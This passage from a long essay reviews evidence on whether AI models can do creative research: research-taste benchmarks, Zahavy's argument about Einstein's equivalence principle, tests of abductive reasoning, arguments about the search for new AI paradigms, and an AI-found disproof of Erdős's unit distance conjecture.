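The published figures fit this explanation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the final score rose by a factor of 2.4 and the compute multiplier by a factor of about four. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the score rose by a factor of only 1.6, but the multiplier rose by about eight. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the curve. The two researchers reduce a related problem by comparing each model with a reference of similar age (GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0) and linking the comparisons, but the references' curves presumably flatten too.

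The rates measure different things. A forecaster needs the compute multiplier to estimate how much more a fixed stock of chips will be able to do. The 3-month figure does not mean that research results become twice as good every three months.

### What the models did with their experiments

To see how the models earned their scores, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions, with web access to look for precedents. A submission counted as tuned if it followed an existing recipe, composed if it combined published methods, modified if it changed the structure of at least one published method, and invented if some part had no precedent in the literature.

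None of the 540 experiments counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Better runs contained less tuning and more combination. The experts' submissions were 20 percent tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified, so the experts invented nothing either. This supports claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, for problems with a clear score and a budget of 40 GPU-hours, since known methods were enough for both the experts and the models. It is little evidence of whether a model could invent something when a problem required it.

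The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point. This probably had little effect on its results, because the tasks were deliberately designed to have low-noise scores. It would matter more for the researcher with six ambiguous training runs.

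A researcher with good taste can also skip an experiment by predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. A model was given each experiment's description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and predicted the next score. They measured the error relative to the usual change in score between consecutive experiments in that run. Always guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61, and random variation prevents any error below about 0.21. The best models have closed roughly half of that gap. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of it by October 2030, a much slower pace than a doubling every three months.

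Some of what looks like taste may be ordinary good practice. In one variant, the two researchers required Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the results that would lead it to stop an experiment early. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with computing power, at 53 percent higher total cost, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. If the gain is real, the model was already capable of working this way but had to be made to do it.

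The clear score is the least realistic part of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model was not told how its work would be scored and could not see any scores along the way. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the lower figures probably understate how the models compare with people. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding how to measure success is a large part of open-ended research, and Opus 5.0 did it more sensibly in these tasks.

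### Choosing the question

Unlike TasteVal, where people chose the problem, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) let the model choose it, though in political science rather than AI. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after seeing summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

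Doctoral students and AI models then graded the proposals in pairs, without knowing which one a model had written and which one was condensed from one of Snyder's papers. For each pair, they chose the design that would answer its own question more convincingly, and the study that would teach them more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

The models' research designs improved abruptly. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but from January 2026 nearly every new model won more often than it lost. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the effect of the policy from whatever led those states to adopt it. Newer models looked for natural experiments, in which some accident, such as a very close election, divides similar cases almost at random.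 Social scientists have well-developed methods for this, so the improvement shows skill at applying known methods to new material.

The models were much worse at choosing questions than at design. According to the Chinese news report *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 percent of the design comparisons, but no OpenAI model won more than half of the question comparisons. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that did significantly better than Snyder at choosing questions.

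Snyder's highly cited papers are a hard standard that most political scientists might also fail to match. He also began choosing questions decades ago, when more good ones were still available. The instruction to imagine that nobody knew the answers removes only part of that advantage, because a model that had read his papers still had to find a different question.

More fundamentally, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore ask whether their field has a real standard of question quality that a model could learn to meet. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The grading was blind, which makes this less plausible unless the graders could recognize the models' style. Disagreement alone would not explain the results either, because a model would then win about half its comparisons.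 A consistent preference for Snyder's questions implies that the graders shared some standard, though it may have come mostly from the AI graders.

Experts in AI safety have similar trouble agreeing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be between about 50 and 70 percent, so it may have done no better than guessing.

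The researchers reached that level of agreement only after discussing their differences in pairs, and the test included only judgments they felt strongly about. Before these two steps, another researcher would have agreed with their choices just 53 percent of the time. The models had no such discussion, so the comparison somewhat favors the researchers. The low initial agreement also shows that even specialists share little of this judgment, so a developer who wanted to train a model to choose good questions would have to decide whose judgment to copy.

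### Taste and conformity

Researchers' later work may be a more reliable guide than their stated preferences. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature published in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan.

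The 2026 papers do not often match each other either, so Zhong and colleagues used the rate at which they do as the human level. On ideas, the agents reached only 18 percent of that rate. The agents' proposals usually came in sets of 300, while an area could have several thousand human papers, but enlarging some of the agents' sets to the size of the human ones raised agreement only a little.

The agents fell behind in machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, as measured by the share of human papers with a match. Both models had received a topic to work on.

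| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that language models are better at finding the problems a field works on than at arriving at its approaches. In one example, a human paper addressed the delay when a mixture-of-experts model has to fetch specialized parts that are not already in fast memory. The researchers retrained the component that selects those parts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI-generated proposal left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts to fetch next. Both approaches are reasonable, so the proposal is not bad just because it differs from the human paper.

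A score for agreement also rewards choosing popular ideas. Chollet complained that almost everyone in AI was working on variations of the same thing, and a model that proposed more of it would do well on this test. The two models in the table show that high agreement can accompany low quality. Eleven experienced reviewers rated a sample of proposals and papers without being told their source. Of the six models tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched some of the fewest and received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' average of 49.5. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match.

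Zhong and colleagues have some evidence against this view. Reviewers rated proposals that matched a human paper an average of 54 out of 100 for expected success, and proposals without a match 47. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker, rather than opportunities the field had overlooked. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same (39 and 38), and the reviewers correctly identified 86 percent of the proposals as AI-written, so their judgments were not really blind. The expected success ratings are also opinions, since nobody has run the proposed experiments.

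Opinions of this kind tend to favour what is familiar. The scientists studied by Bao and colleagues preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue a model's hypothesis whatever its rated quality. Bao and colleagues also trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. It predicted their preferences up to 27 percent better than leading models did, and agreed with them more closely than reviewers agreed with each other. So a model can learn scientific taste, in the sense of what scientists like, but it would presumably learn their caution too. In 2016, such a model might well have given a low rating to a proposal to remove recurrence from translation systems.

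### How far the results fit together

In IdeaTaste, models come closer to people on problems than on approaches, while in SnyderBench (Hall and Myers's test) they are better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. These results appear to conflict, but problems are broader than approaches and so easier to match. The 2026 papers shared problems with one another 3.5 to 7 times as often as they shared approaches, depending on the area. Sharing a problem with a published paper also shows only that somebody else thought it worth working on, whereas Hall and Myers asked which question was more important.

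The poor results on approaches are also less worrying than they seem. Zhong and colleagues mostly used small or inexpensive models, and their agents wrote proposals without running any experiments. The leading models in TasteVal proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and could abandon an approach that scored badly. A mediocre first idea matters less when agents can get a clear result within hours and see that it doesn't work. When results are less clear, agents can instead drop a promising direction because of poor data. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes agents doing this in shadow evaluations.

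On present evidence, models can learn good judgment within a given problem, at least when the problem has a fast and reliable score. That conclusion rests on measured outcomes, though from only eight tasks. The evidence that they choose problems badly is weaker. It comes from one branch of political science, 92 pairs of safety proposals and a preprint about 936 agents, and much of it depends on judges who disagree with one another. There is still good reason to expect models to be worse at choosing problems than at making decisions within them, because developers can more easily train models on quick feedback. A training run can show within hours whether an experiment was worth doing, but a field may take years to decide whether a question was worth asking.

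Forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to this difference. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimated probability that improvements in taste alone could make AI research accelerate continuously rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, partly because they depend on the assumption that the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to design experiments. The results from political science are evidence against that assumption, but nobody has yet run a comparable test in AI research.

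## General relativity and the argument that models cannot make the creative step

Models that choose research problems badly might learn to choose better ones. But Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot take one step that scientific invention requires, however well they do everything else. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, asks whether an AI system that knew what Einstein knew could have invented general relativity. Zahavy answers that current language models could not have. If he is right, and general intelligence requires a step of the same kind, then claim C, that automating AI research would lead to general intelligence, fails for agents built on these models.

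### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy classifies inferences as the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce did, by how they combine a rule, a case and a result. The examples below are invented.

| | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | High learning rates make training unstable, and this run has a high rate, so it will be unstable |
| Induction | Many cases and results | Rule | Twenty runs with high rates were unstable and twenty with low rates were not, so high rates make training unstable |
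| Abduction | Rule and surprising result | Case, or a new rule | This run is unstable, and a high rate would explain it, so perhaps the rate is too high |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. In the last example, the cause could also be a bug or bad data.

The example of abduction is easy because the explanation is already on a list of known causes. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can do this kind of abduction, much as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent an explanation nobody has yet put into words. He calls this harder kind "manipulative abduction" and thinks it requires acting on an imagined situation to see what happens.

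### The falling observer

In Newton's physics, an object has two kinds of mass. Gravitational mass m_g sets how strongly gravity pulls on it, and inertial mass m_i sets how strongly it resists acceleration. Where g is the strength of gravity, a falling object accelerates at

a = (m_g / m_i) · g.

If inertial and gravitational mass are equal, everything falls at the same rate. Newton confirmed that they are equal to within about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to within one part in a billion. Newton's theory used this equality but did not explain it.

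The theory had one known failure in its predictions. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. Mercury goes around the Sun about 415 times in a century, and a full circle is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so as a share of the planet's motion the discrepancy is

43 / (415 × 1,296,000) ≈ 0.00000008.

Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and therefore no reason to rebuild physics. It might well have added Vulcan too, since curved spacetime makes a theory more complicated at first and simpler only later. Most of the evidence for general relativity, such as Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came after the theory.

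Einstein started from a thought experiment in 1907, when he realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of a coin and a key, nothing pulls on either, but the floor rises to meet both at the same moment. From inside, this looks exactly like gravity. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same phenomenon, which is now called the equivalence principle. Under this principle, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is a law rather than a coincidence.

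Zahavy thinks Einstein could not have induced this principle, because the data were too scarce, or deduced it, because it was itself a premise. In his view, Einstein reached it by mentally simulating the sensation of falling. Language models have learned only the words for that sensation, so Zahavy thinks they cannot make the same step.

Zahavy treats the work from 1913 to 1915, when Einstein was looking for the right equations, as deduction and search, which he thinks models can do. Given Einstein's assumptions, he writes, a modern model could plausibly derive the final equations:

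R_ik − ½ · g_ik · R = −κ · T_ik.

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

### World models as a remedy

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems physically consistent world models, programs that simulate how an environment responds to actions. A video generator can show an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos. A program such as Google DeepMind's Genie also lets an agent intervene. In a better version, an agent could cut the cable of a simulated elevator and observe what happens inside. Zahavy limits this proposal to the physical sciences and expects other fields to need a different kind of simulation.

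Simulation was probably not the missing ingredient. Newton's laws are enough to predict what the physicist in the box will see. The floor accelerates upward at g and the released coin doesn't accelerate, so relative to the floor the coin accelerates downward at g, whatever its mass. Physicists could have done this calculation two centuries earlier. Einstein's contribution was to treat the result as a fact about gravity instead of a quirk of accelerating boxes, and running a simulator would not have shown him that he should.

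Zahavy partly anticipates this. He divides the thought experiment into imagining an observation and explaining it, and says the critical bottleneck is turning a simulation into axioms. World models mainly help with the imagining. He cites the ARC puzzles as an existing test of the explaining, and models have since scored almost perfectly on the later versions. So models can now do much of what he calls explaining, at least in small worlds where someone else has arranged what there is to observe.

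### Planck's quantum

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree with Zahavy's conclusion but reject his explanation. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics allowed exchanges of any size, and it implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. With Planck's rule, one unit at a high frequency costs more energy than is usually available, so the total stays finite. Planck found this rule without imagining how anything feels.

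Balani and Panda think Einstein took the creative step because keeping the old theory had become intolerable. They argue that a language model uses the same energy on a wrong answer as on a right one, so nothing forces it to give up a failing theory. They cite tests in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent on harder problems while its uncertainty about the next word barely changed.

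The example is better evidence against Zahavy than for their own theory. Historians of physics usually give the infinite energy a small role in Planck's thinking. New infrared measurements had contradicted the formula he was trying to justify, so he found one that fitted them and then looked for a derivation. He took the method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who had been counting arrangements of discrete units since the 1870s. On this account, Planck had both an error signal and a borrowed technique. The penalty for an error can also come from outside the model. The agents that translated Bun kept using computing power until its tests passed, so their mistakes did use energy.

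Balani and Panda also report an objection by Michael Farmer. He thinks most scientific abduction may need a body, but he makes an exception for "identity abduction," in which someone recognizes that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example. Having a body was clearly not enough to discover it, since people before Einstein had bodies and did not.

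### Whether the incapacity is structural

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump. Taken literally, this is hard to defend. A language model gives token i a score xᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ).

A language model computes the probability of each token with an exponential function, which is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, the model can therefore produce any text, including a statement of the equivalence principle even if it has never seen one. Whether it will do so in practice depends on the probability. An idea that depends on three unusual choices, each made one time in ten, will turn up about once in a thousand attempts. One that depends on ten choices, each made one time in a hundred, will turn up once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never.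 Zahavy gives reasons to expect the probability to be small but no way to estimate it.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, makes a different structural argument, that models only appear to perform abduction, because they have learned the statistical patterns of explanations that people wrote. This may be a fair description of how models work, but relying on those patterns limits what models can discover only if the patterns never lead to a new and correct explanation. The paper does make one testable prediction, that a model may fail when a puzzle has a twist unlike anything in its training data.

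Some evidence suggests that a model's capacity for discovery depends on its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes models trained on collections with different shares of "monofacts," or facts that appear only once. The share of monofacts was a key factor in how well the models predicted results in materials science and gene regulation from after their training data ended. Since developers can adjust this capacity by changing the training data, the models' design does not seem to rule it out. But the answers had a known form, so these discoveries were much smaller steps than devising a new set of axioms.

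Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an experiment in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as suggesting that a model be trained only on texts up to 1911 to see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A 1911 cutoff is too late to test Zahavy's claim. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review of relativity, and in 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. A model trained on those papers would start with the idea that Zahavy thinks it cannot reach. To test whether a model can reach that idea, the data would have to stop before the review appeared.

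*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article on the Weizmann Institute's website, describes a more careful procedure. Developers would submit their system's design and training method before a committee chose a past breakthrough, so they couldn't prepare for relativity in particular. The committee would also have to remove everything written after the discovery, which is difficult.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models trained on historical text about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can describe an event from after its cutoff, later text has probably slipped into its training data. The check works only if the model can also recall events from before the cutoff, because a model that recalls nothing would pass even if later text had leaked in. In the larger experiment, likewise, a success would mean little if later text had leaked in, and a failure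 would mean little if there were too few old texts to train a capable model.

### Smaller tests of abduction

Researchers can test abduction without recreating Einstein's situation in 1907 by changing the rules of a formal system and asking a model what changed. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) presents such a test, called Elenchos. A model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for writing functions), and a second version that may have altered rules. It has to decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

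The models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying how. They did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of the changes. More time to reason seemed to help only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

An invented example shows why the second task is harder. Suppose somebody has secretly altered a system's arithmetic so that every addition comes out one too high and every subtraction one too low. Getting 8 for 5 + 2 reveals that something is wrong, but it also fits other explanations, such as the system reading every 2 as a 3. And 5 + 2 − 2 still gives 5, because the two changes cancel. To find both changes, a solver has to think of rival explanations and choose tests that distinguish between them.

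This result is worrying for claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, because the task resembles that of a researcher who can see that her training run has gone wrong but not why. The task is also much easier than Einstein's, because the model knows the original rules and knows that somebody may have edited them. A model that cannot reliably do it has little prospect of finding new laws of physics unaided. But these failures differ from the one Zahavy describes. A model that finds one of two changes has performed abduction but stopped too soon, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations settled on an approach early.

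A second test had far better results. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, divide the jump into four steps and measure the second, which is abandoning a default answer that the evidence rules out. In their simplest problem, a starting item leads to a hidden set, and the hidden set leads to a final item. The solver has to describe the hidden set. The default answer is a set with one element, but the conditions rule this out:

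- There is an operation on the set that, when applied twice, puts everything back.
- The operation leaves in place the element that the starting item leads to.
- The operation moves at least one element.
- The set has at most three elements.

With one element, nothing can move. With two, one has to stay in place, so the other cannot move either. The set must therefore have three elements, one that stays and two that trade places.

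On a group of longer problems of this type, three leading models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all runs, the 14 models gave the excluded default only once in 13,300 answers. This is strong evidence that models don't simply repeat the most familiar answer.

However, Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. In 1907, nobody had given Einstein a list of conditions that ruled out Newton's theory. Once the conditions are known, finding the three-element set is close to deduction, and Zahavy already accepts that models can deduce. The two tests are therefore reasonably consistent. Models can replace a default when someone states what is wrong with it, but they do worse when they have to work that out from behavior. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large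 Language Models* (2026) supports this with a simpler comparison, in which models generally did worse on abductive problems than on deductive ones.

### How much of the step was already there

Zahavy's own history shows that Einstein had a contradiction between two theories to work from, even without failed predictions. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI could find this contradiction by searching the literature, and he considers it a deductive task to propose a field theory of gravity modelled on James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism. By 1912, at least one other physicist, Gunnar Nordström, was also trying to make gravity compatible with special relativity.

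Much of the rest came from other people. Ernst Mach had questioned why unaccelerated observers should have a special status. Max von Laue had worked out the quantity on the right side of the final equations. Bernhard Riemann had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and friend of Einstein's, pointed Einstein to it. By 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert was competing with Einstein to find the equations.

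The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was also a clearer signal than its small size suggests. If astronomers knew the drift to within 2 arcseconds, the discrepancy was more than 20 times the measurement error, and a statistical method that accounts for precision would have flagged it as a serious failure. Proposing Vulcan was a reasonable first response, because the same reasoning had recently led astronomers to Neptune. Physicists responded similarly when experiments failed to detect the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. A model that patches a theory before replacing it would be doing what most good physicists did.

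There may also have been another route to general relativity. Balani and Panda describe a reply to Zahavy in which Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, with little more than deduction. The example is limited because Feynman knew the result he was aiming for and used physics that did not exist in 1907, but it does suggest that a discovery can require a great leap at one time and a much smaller one a few decades later.

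Einstein's own step was smaller than inventing general relativity from nothing, but it was still remarkable. Every physicist knew that inertial and gravitational mass were equal, and Einstein took this as the clue to a new theory of gravity. That is closer to choosing the right problem than to going beyond language, and models have so far done poorly at choosing problems.

### Whether AI research needs such a step

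The main advances in AI so far did not require a comparable creative step. The transformer, one of Clark's two exceptions to his comparison of AI research with Lego, removed recurrence from systems that already used attention, and a test score soon showed that it worked. AI researchers can also run thousands of experiments on the system they are trying to understand, which Einstein could not do.

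Zahavy's argument is stronger when applied to claim C. If general intelligence needs a design quite unlike a language model, agents that try to raise scores on current benchmarks would be in the same position as his error-minimizing physicist. As language models approach perfect scores, fewer errors remain to suggest that the design is wrong. The agents would tend to patch any remaining weakness, for example with more training data of the right kind, and such patches usually work.

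But AI also has known anomalies, as Newton's theory of gravity did with Mercury's orbit. Language models need far more text to become fluent than a child hears, and Patel complains that they do not improve with practice as an employee would. Researchers know about both problems and can measure them. Agents could therefore have a reason to look for a different design, provided someone asks them to reduce these problems instead of raising the usual scores.

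Several writers on AI safety doubt that present methods will lead to general intelligence. In a 2025 dialogue on whether confident short timelines make sense, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that present models lack the originality that general intelligence needs, and that their command of what people have already written is poor evidence for it. Abram Demski gave more weight to what the models can already do. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), expected language models to become more useful without becoming generally intelligent. All three wrote before the 2026 results, which weaken the case that models cannot handle anything new but provide much less evidence about whether they can originate a research direction.

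Steven Byrnes, in his 2025 series *Foom & Doom*, also expects general intelligence to come from a different paradigm, but he thinks this paradigm would need very little further research to reach superintelligence. If he is right, automating today's research would matter less than claim C assumes, because agents would spend most of their effort improving the wrong kind of system and would have little left to do once somebody found the right kind. They could still make a large difference by finding it sooner.

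### Searching for a new paradigm

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the need for a new paradigm would not delay general intelligence by much. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance happened A years ago, a simple version of the rule gives the probability that the next one arrives within t years:

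P = t / (A + t).

The transformer was nine years old when the post appeared, so the probability of an equally important advance is one-half within nine years and one-quarter within three. An advance as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, has a one-quarter probability of arriving within about five years.

The rule uses no information about AI except the date of the last advance, so the result depends heavily on which advance one chooses. The post dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early form of neural network, to 1967. If general intelligence requires an advance that fundamental, the same formula gives a one-quarter chance of getting it within about 20 years. The calculation also assumes that the next big advance will be the one that general intelligence needs. Transformers were an enormous advance, but the people the post is answering think they were a wrong turn.

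The post's second, more interesting argument is that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would try the proposals they already have until one worked. They also have far more computing power than the inventors of the transformer did, so they could scale up a new design quickly.

Even without creativity, agents could do the same thing on a larger scale by combining old proposals, varying them and testing the results. Any AI design that runs on a computer is a program, and agents can write programs, so the right design is among the things they could produce. They would then not need a single brilliant insight. This is the best reply to Zahavy, but it assumes that the search would take a feasible amount of computing and that agents could recognize a successful design.

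Suppose that a fraction p of the agents' proposals contain the new paradigm, and that a small test recognizes it with probability d. On average, the agents will have to test

1 / (p · d)

proposals before they find it. They will also have to follow up every false alarm. In the invented example below, one proposal in 100,000 is right, a small test takes 1,000 GPU-hours and a follow-up takes 100,000.

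| | Good test | Poor test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognizing the paradigm | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Proposals tested | 111,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False alarms | 111 | 10,000 |
| GPU-hours for small tests | 111 million | 1 billion |
| GPU-hours for follow-ups | 11 million | 1 billion |
| Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour | About $300 million | $5 billion |

A large laboratory could pay for either search. But if only one proposal in 100 million is right, the costs rise a thousandfold, to $300 billion and $5 trillion. Search therefore answers the argument only if agents' proposals are fairly good to begin with, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste, none of the experiments they classified contained anything unprecedented. A new paradigm might still be a new combination of old parts, as the transformer largely was.

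Einstein's search shows how much depends on recognizing a correct candidate. By 1913, he and Grossmann had written down a quantity almost identical to the one in the final theory. They checked whether it reproduced Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity, wrongly concluded that it did not because they had made a false assumption about what weak gravity looks like, and discarded it. The mistake set them back more than two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could have caught it by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He lists seven principles that Einstein wanted to keep. Adding the mistaken assumption gives 2^8 = 256 subsets, which is a small number for a computer, although somebody would still have to know which assumptions to list.

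Agents searching for a new kind of AI could make the same mistake. In the shadow evaluations, an agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments. Such a search would probably not have rejected the transformer, because it and the older design can both be scored on predicting text, and the transformer scores better even at a very small size. A design that does not learn by predicting text could not be compared this way. It would be fairer to test how quickly the design learns unfamiliar games, as ARC does. But a small early version might fail every game, as most language models did for years, and the agents could not tell it from a bad idea.

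## Open mathematical problems solved by models

A finished mathematical proof, unlike an early design for a new kind of AI, is either correct or not, however odd it looks. People have also tried and failed to solve open problems, which is evidence that no ready method exists. Models' solutions to these problems are therefore the hardest results to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat known methods, provided that the problems really were open and people had tried to solve them.

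### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Some have occupied whole fields, and others have received almost no attention. Early in 2026, Google DeepMind used its agent Aletheia on 700 of them that a public website listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that Aletheia settled 13. For eight of these, the agent found a solution that somebody had already published. The other five solutions seemed new, and the team judged one of them mildly interesting.

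Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in existing papers and some of the 700 problems were not really open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) mentions an Erdős problem that had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Liu describes the other early successes as mostly minor problems solved with known methods, so they gave sceptics little reason to change their minds.

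### The unit distance problem

The result that did change minds came in May 2026, on a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs.

One can do better by counting pairs at distance 5 instead. From any point well inside the grid, the steps (5, 0), (3, 4) and their variations in other directions lead to 12 points at distance 5, so there are about 6n pairs. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of five turns all these distances into 1. At a distance of √325, there are 24 neighbours and about 12n pairs. By choosing the distance well, Erdős reached

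n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent falls back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this happens in every arrangement, and for nearly 80 years nobody found a fundamentally better one.

OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 when n is a million, but the result disproves the conjecture because the exponent does not approach 1 as n grows.

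The construction generalizes Erdős's grid. The point (3, 4) can be written as 3 + 4i, where i is the square root of −1. Such numbers, with whole-number parts, are called Gaussian integers. Since 3 + 4i has length 5, (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1, and other primes give more numbers of length 1. Erdős used more and more primes within the Gaussian integers, while the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems.

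A larger system behaves like a grid in a space with 2f dimensions, where f grows with the system. The model takes the grid points in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane, like a shadow. It uses systems in which a number that has length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in every other projection. Such a step therefore usually stays inside the region, and the shadow contains many pairs at distance 1. Suppose there are A^f points and each has about B^f neighbours at distance 1, with B above 1. Ignoring a factor of one-half, the exponent is

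log(A^f · B^f) / log(A^f) = 1 + log B / log A.

Because f cancels out, the exponent does not change as the number of points grows. With invented values of 1,000 for A and 1.1 for B, the exponent is about 1.014.

The difficulty is keeping A and B constant. In most sequences of number systems, the grid becomes sparser as the systems grow, which eliminates the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that some infinite sequences avoid this, and number theorists had since used their result to construct codes and sphere packings.

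### How original the construction was

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and gave their individual opinions in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas."

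They also traced the main ingredients to earlier work. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained why nobody had combined them. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that almost everyone believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough advanced number theory to finish the argument. Sawin added that the natural first attempt is discouraging, because any single larger number system gives Erdős's old bound again. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a sequence of systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but it seemed too intimidating to pursue.

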